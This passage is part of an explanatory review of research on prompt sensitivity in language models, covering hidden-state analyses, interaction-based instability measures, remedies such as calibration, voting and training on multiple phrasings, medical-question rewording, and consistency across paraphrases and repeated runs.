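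Liu and Chu calculated this bound for 11 models with 12 templates. In the three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, the distance between the hidden states grew from almost zero in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank, but not enough to stop the bound from rising. Liu and Chu conclude that language models push equivalent prompts apart instead of clustering them, and that this makes it hard to keep the change in log probability close to zero.

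However, the change can be small even when the upper bound is large. If g is (3, 4) and Δh is (4, −3), both vectors have length 5 and the bound is 25, but their inner product is 12 − 12 = 0. The hidden state has moved in a direction that doesn't affect the answer. This is the same as the distinction between worst-case and average sensitivity.

The bound can also be too small, because it relies on a first-order approximation, which ignores curvature and may well be inaccurate at a distance of 70.

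The comparison with clustering is also limited because the clustering result comes from an image classifier, for which Liu and Chu scaled every feature vector to length 1 before measuring distances. Two vectors of length 1 are at most 2 apart, so the language models' distances of up to 70 must come from unscaled vectors. Such distances can grow simply because the vectors get longer from layer to layer. Within each family of models, those with higher bounds tended to score higher on Zhuo and colleagues' per-question measure, but each family had only two or three members.

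A second experiment tested whether the distance causes the change. While a model processed one prompt, Liu and Chu replaced its hidden state at a chosen layer with the one from an equivalent prompt. In the four-billion-parameter version of Qwen1.5, the average difference in log probability on ARC-Challenge was 2.49 without the replacement. It fell to 1.66 when they replaced the state a quarter of the way through the network, 1.06 halfway through and 0.73 at three quarters. Replacing it at three quarters reduced the typical difference in probability from a factor of 12 to a factor of 2. All 11 models showed the same pattern.

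This experiment is better evidence than the bound because it measures changes in the output. But copying one run's hidden state into another guarantees some of the similarity between their outputs, since the remaining layers then work from the same numbers. The experiment therefore shows that wording affects the output through the hidden state, which must be true anyway, but it doesn't show that the distance between hidden states is what matters. A stricter test would move the hidden state by the same distance in different directions and compare the effects.

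Liu and Chu also found that typing errors usually moved the hidden state furthest, followed by changes to spacing, capital letters and punctuation, and then by synonyms. A typing error can split a familiar word into unfamiliar tokens, which may explain the order.

In most of the models, the template accounted for more of the variation in the next token's raw score than the question did. This need not affect the answers. A template that ends with "reply A, B, C or D" should make all four letters more likely, but raising their scores equally doesn't change which one is highest.

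All 11 models are small by current standards. The largest has four billion parameters, and three are versions of GPT-2 from 2019, so the results may not apply to the best current models.

### Changes inside the model when the answer stays the same

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, looked for instability that the final answers don't reveal. They measured how combinations of words affect a model's score for the correct answer. For two words, the effect of the combination is

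score with both − score with only the first − score with only the second + score with neither.

If these scores are 2.0, 0.5, 0.3 and 0, the combination adds 1.2 beyond what the words contribute separately. Larger combinations use a longer formula of the same kind, and all the effects add up exactly to the model's score.

In one example, the model had to choose which of four animals does not lay eggs. Changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" in the template changed its choice from dogs, the correct answer, to chickens. The effect of "lay" and "eggs" together hardly changed, from 0.62 to 0.61, but the effect of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" together fell from 0.52 to −0.06. Even when the answer stayed the same, most of the important effects changed sign or at least doubled or halved.

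To compare models, Qin and colleagues divide the change in each effect by its average size under the two templates. This score is 0.03 for the pair of words above and 2, the maximum, for the group of four. Each of 50 open models had an average score between 1.27 and 1.75, which suggests severe instability. But an effect that changes sign always scores 2, even if it is small under both templates, so the score can exaggerate changes that hardly affect the answer. It does have some practical meaning, because models with higher scores also gave less consistent answers.

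Larger models had lower scores than smaller ones from the same series. Scores were also lower for models trained to follow instructions, and for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Mixture-of-experts models send each token to only some parts of the network, and a change in formatting may change which parts.

Other evidence on model size is mixed. Zhuo and colleagues found Llama3-70B-Instruct the most robust of eight models, but the Qwen1.5 models were about equally sensitive from 7 to 72 billion parameters. Sadrieh cites a 2024 study in which the standard deviation across prompts was slightly higher for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama-2 (0.156) than for the 7-billion-parameter version (0.133). Robustness also varies by task. Qwen1.5-14B-Chat was robust on common-sense questions but the most sensitive of the eight models on competition mathematics.

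### Making answers more consistent

The simplest remedy is to include a worked example in the prompt. Zhuo et al. and Qin et al. both found that the first example usually reduces sensitivity more than later ones do. An example shows the model what kind of answer to give, so the surrounding format matters less.

Sadrieh reviews several other methods that leave the model unchanged. One corrects for a template's bias towards certain answers. The user replaces the question with something empty, such as "N/A", and records the probability of each answer. Suppose the model gives A 70% and B 30% for the empty question, and 60% and 40% for a real one. Dividing the real probabilities by the empty ones gives 0.86 for A and 1.33 for B, so the corrected answer is B.

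Another method is to ask the question in several ways and take the most common answer. In the four-question example, a vote across the templates gets every question right, although each template alone gets only three. But voting can't correct an error that most phrasings share, and asking four times takes four times as much computation. Searching for a better template is less useful if the best one differs from question to question.

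A more permanent solution is to train the model on several phrasings of each example. Sadrieh trained four models on 48 datasets with human-written templates. Randomly mixing all the phrasings raised the average score on unseen tasks by 1.4 to 4.1 points compared with using one phrasing per dataset. In the two smallest models, adding phrasings also made individual answers more stable, though each additional one tended to help less.

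Training on several phrasings at once has a drawback, because different phrasings can change the same weight in opposite directions. In the two Llama models, this happened between at least two phrasings for about 60% of the weights. Averaging the changes across phrasings cancelled nearly a fifth of the total change.

To reduce this cancellation, Sadrieh adapted a method for merging separately trained models. For each weight, the method discards the smallest changes, checks whether the positive or negative changes have the larger total, and averages only the changes in that direction. If the changes left from three phrasings are +3, +1 and −2, the plain average is 0.67, while this method gives 2.

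On the two smallest models, this roughly halved the variance of individual scores across templates, excluding questions the model never answered correctly. On the two eight-billion-parameter models, the advantage disappeared. These larger models were trained with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights instead of the whole network, so their size may not be the reason. Sadrieh suspects that changes to these added weights are harder to combine.

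More consistent answers aren't necessarily better ones. The new method gave the same answer under every template for four of six questions, which were chosen because the ordinary training method gave very unstable answers to them. One of those four consistent answers was wrong.

### Rewording medical questions

*When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) tested five models on 100 questions from a medical exam benchmark. With the original wording, 98% to 99% of the responses were valid. The share fell to about 96% when synonyms replaced medical terms, and to between 93% and 95% when the sentence structure also changed. In one example, a rearranged description of a patient with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease led the model to diagnose fluid in the lungs instead.

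Alkaeed's main results measure the share of valid responses and their similarity to reference answers, not the share of correct diagnoses. Alkaeed nevertheless describes the decline as a loss of accuracy and warns that small changes in phrasing can produce harmful advice. With 100 questions, a rate of 94% has a standard error of about 2.4 points. The models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, are also old. The MedGemma study is stronger evidence of a medical problem because it directly counted how often paraphrases changed answers about chest X-rays.

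Deciding whether a changed medical answer is a fault also requires checking that the new wording means the same thing as the original. Alkaeed used automatic similarity scores for this, but acknowledges that they can miss a negation or the stage of a disease. For example, the answer should change if the reworded question leaves out "no" before "chest pain".

### Paraphrases and repeated runs in newer models

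Li, Chen and colleagues (October 2026) checked the meaning of their paraphrases more carefully in *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, which asks models what to protect first in everyday emergencies. For example, steady rain starts to fall on a dog in a waterproof coat and on an unframed watercolour. Models often choose the dog, even though it is in little danger and the painting will soon be ruined. Four people who answered the same questions always chose the object.

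One model rewrote all 285 questions, and two others checked each rewrite for changes in meaning. The researchers kept the 262 that both accepted, then put each one to four models four times. The table shows how often the models chose the person or animal:

| Model | Original | Paraphrase | 95% interval for the change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.7% | 11.7% | −6.3 to +0.3 |
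| GLM 5.3 Flash | 17.4% | 19.5% | −4.8 to +9.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 16.7% | 15.7% | −5.6 to +3.8 |
| Jev 1.13 | 78.6% | 73.0% | −22.3 to +9.8 |

Every interval includes zero, so the study found no reliable shift in any of the four models. The intervals for the first three make a large overall shift unlikely. For Jev, which returns a choice instead of text, the interval is too wide to rule one out. The questions come from only 34 basic scenarios, so 262 paraphrases provide less information than 262 unrelated questions would. Opposite changes on individual questions could also cancel out in these overall rates, as they did for Gemma-2.

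A model's answers can vary even when the same question is repeated, so a fair test of wording has to compare paraphrased questions with repeated ones. Suppose a model chooses the dog 10% of the time, whatever the wording. Two runs will then give different answers 18% of the time (2 × 0.1 × 0.9). If paraphrased versions differ in 20% of cases, only two percentage points of that are due to the wording. Hua and colleagues, Sadrieh, and Zhuo and colleagues avoided this problem by having the models always pick the most probable next token.

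Li and colleagues did allow random choices and put each original question to the models four times. They counted a model as consistent on a question if it never switched between the two options. Many models let users choose how much reasoning they do before answering, and this often made a large difference:

| Model | Consistent, least reasoning | Consistent, highest or adaptive setting |
|---|---|---|
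| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 85% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65% | 90% |
| Kimi K3 | 65% | 85% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 62% | 82% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 31% | 54% |
| MiniMax M3 | 25% | 84% |

A small amount of randomness can produce a low figure. If a model chooses the dog 10% of the time on every question, the probability that all four runs agree is only 0.9⁴ + 0.1⁴, or 66%. The questions also involve a conflict between two priorities, so the models may be more consistent on questions with one clear answer. In a simpler version where both options were objects, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 never switched answers, though it had only ten questions.

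GPT-5.6 Sol was equally consistent with no reasoning and with the most reasoning, but it chose the person or animal in 31% of its responses with no reasoning and in only 3% with the most. A model can therefore have the same consistency score at two settings and still behave differently.

Each of these tests involves a single decision, while an AI agent takes many steps and can build on its own earlier choices. If an agent has a 2% chance of making a different choice at each of 20 steps, about a third of its runs will include at least one difference. Not all of these differences will matter, but some may change every later step.

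The test setup can also have a large effect on an agent's score. According to ARC Prize, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 (unrelated to ARC-Challenge) with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard setup. A setup can determine an agent's tools, what it remembers between steps, and the wording of its instructions, so the 30-point gap doesn't measure prompt sensitivity alone.
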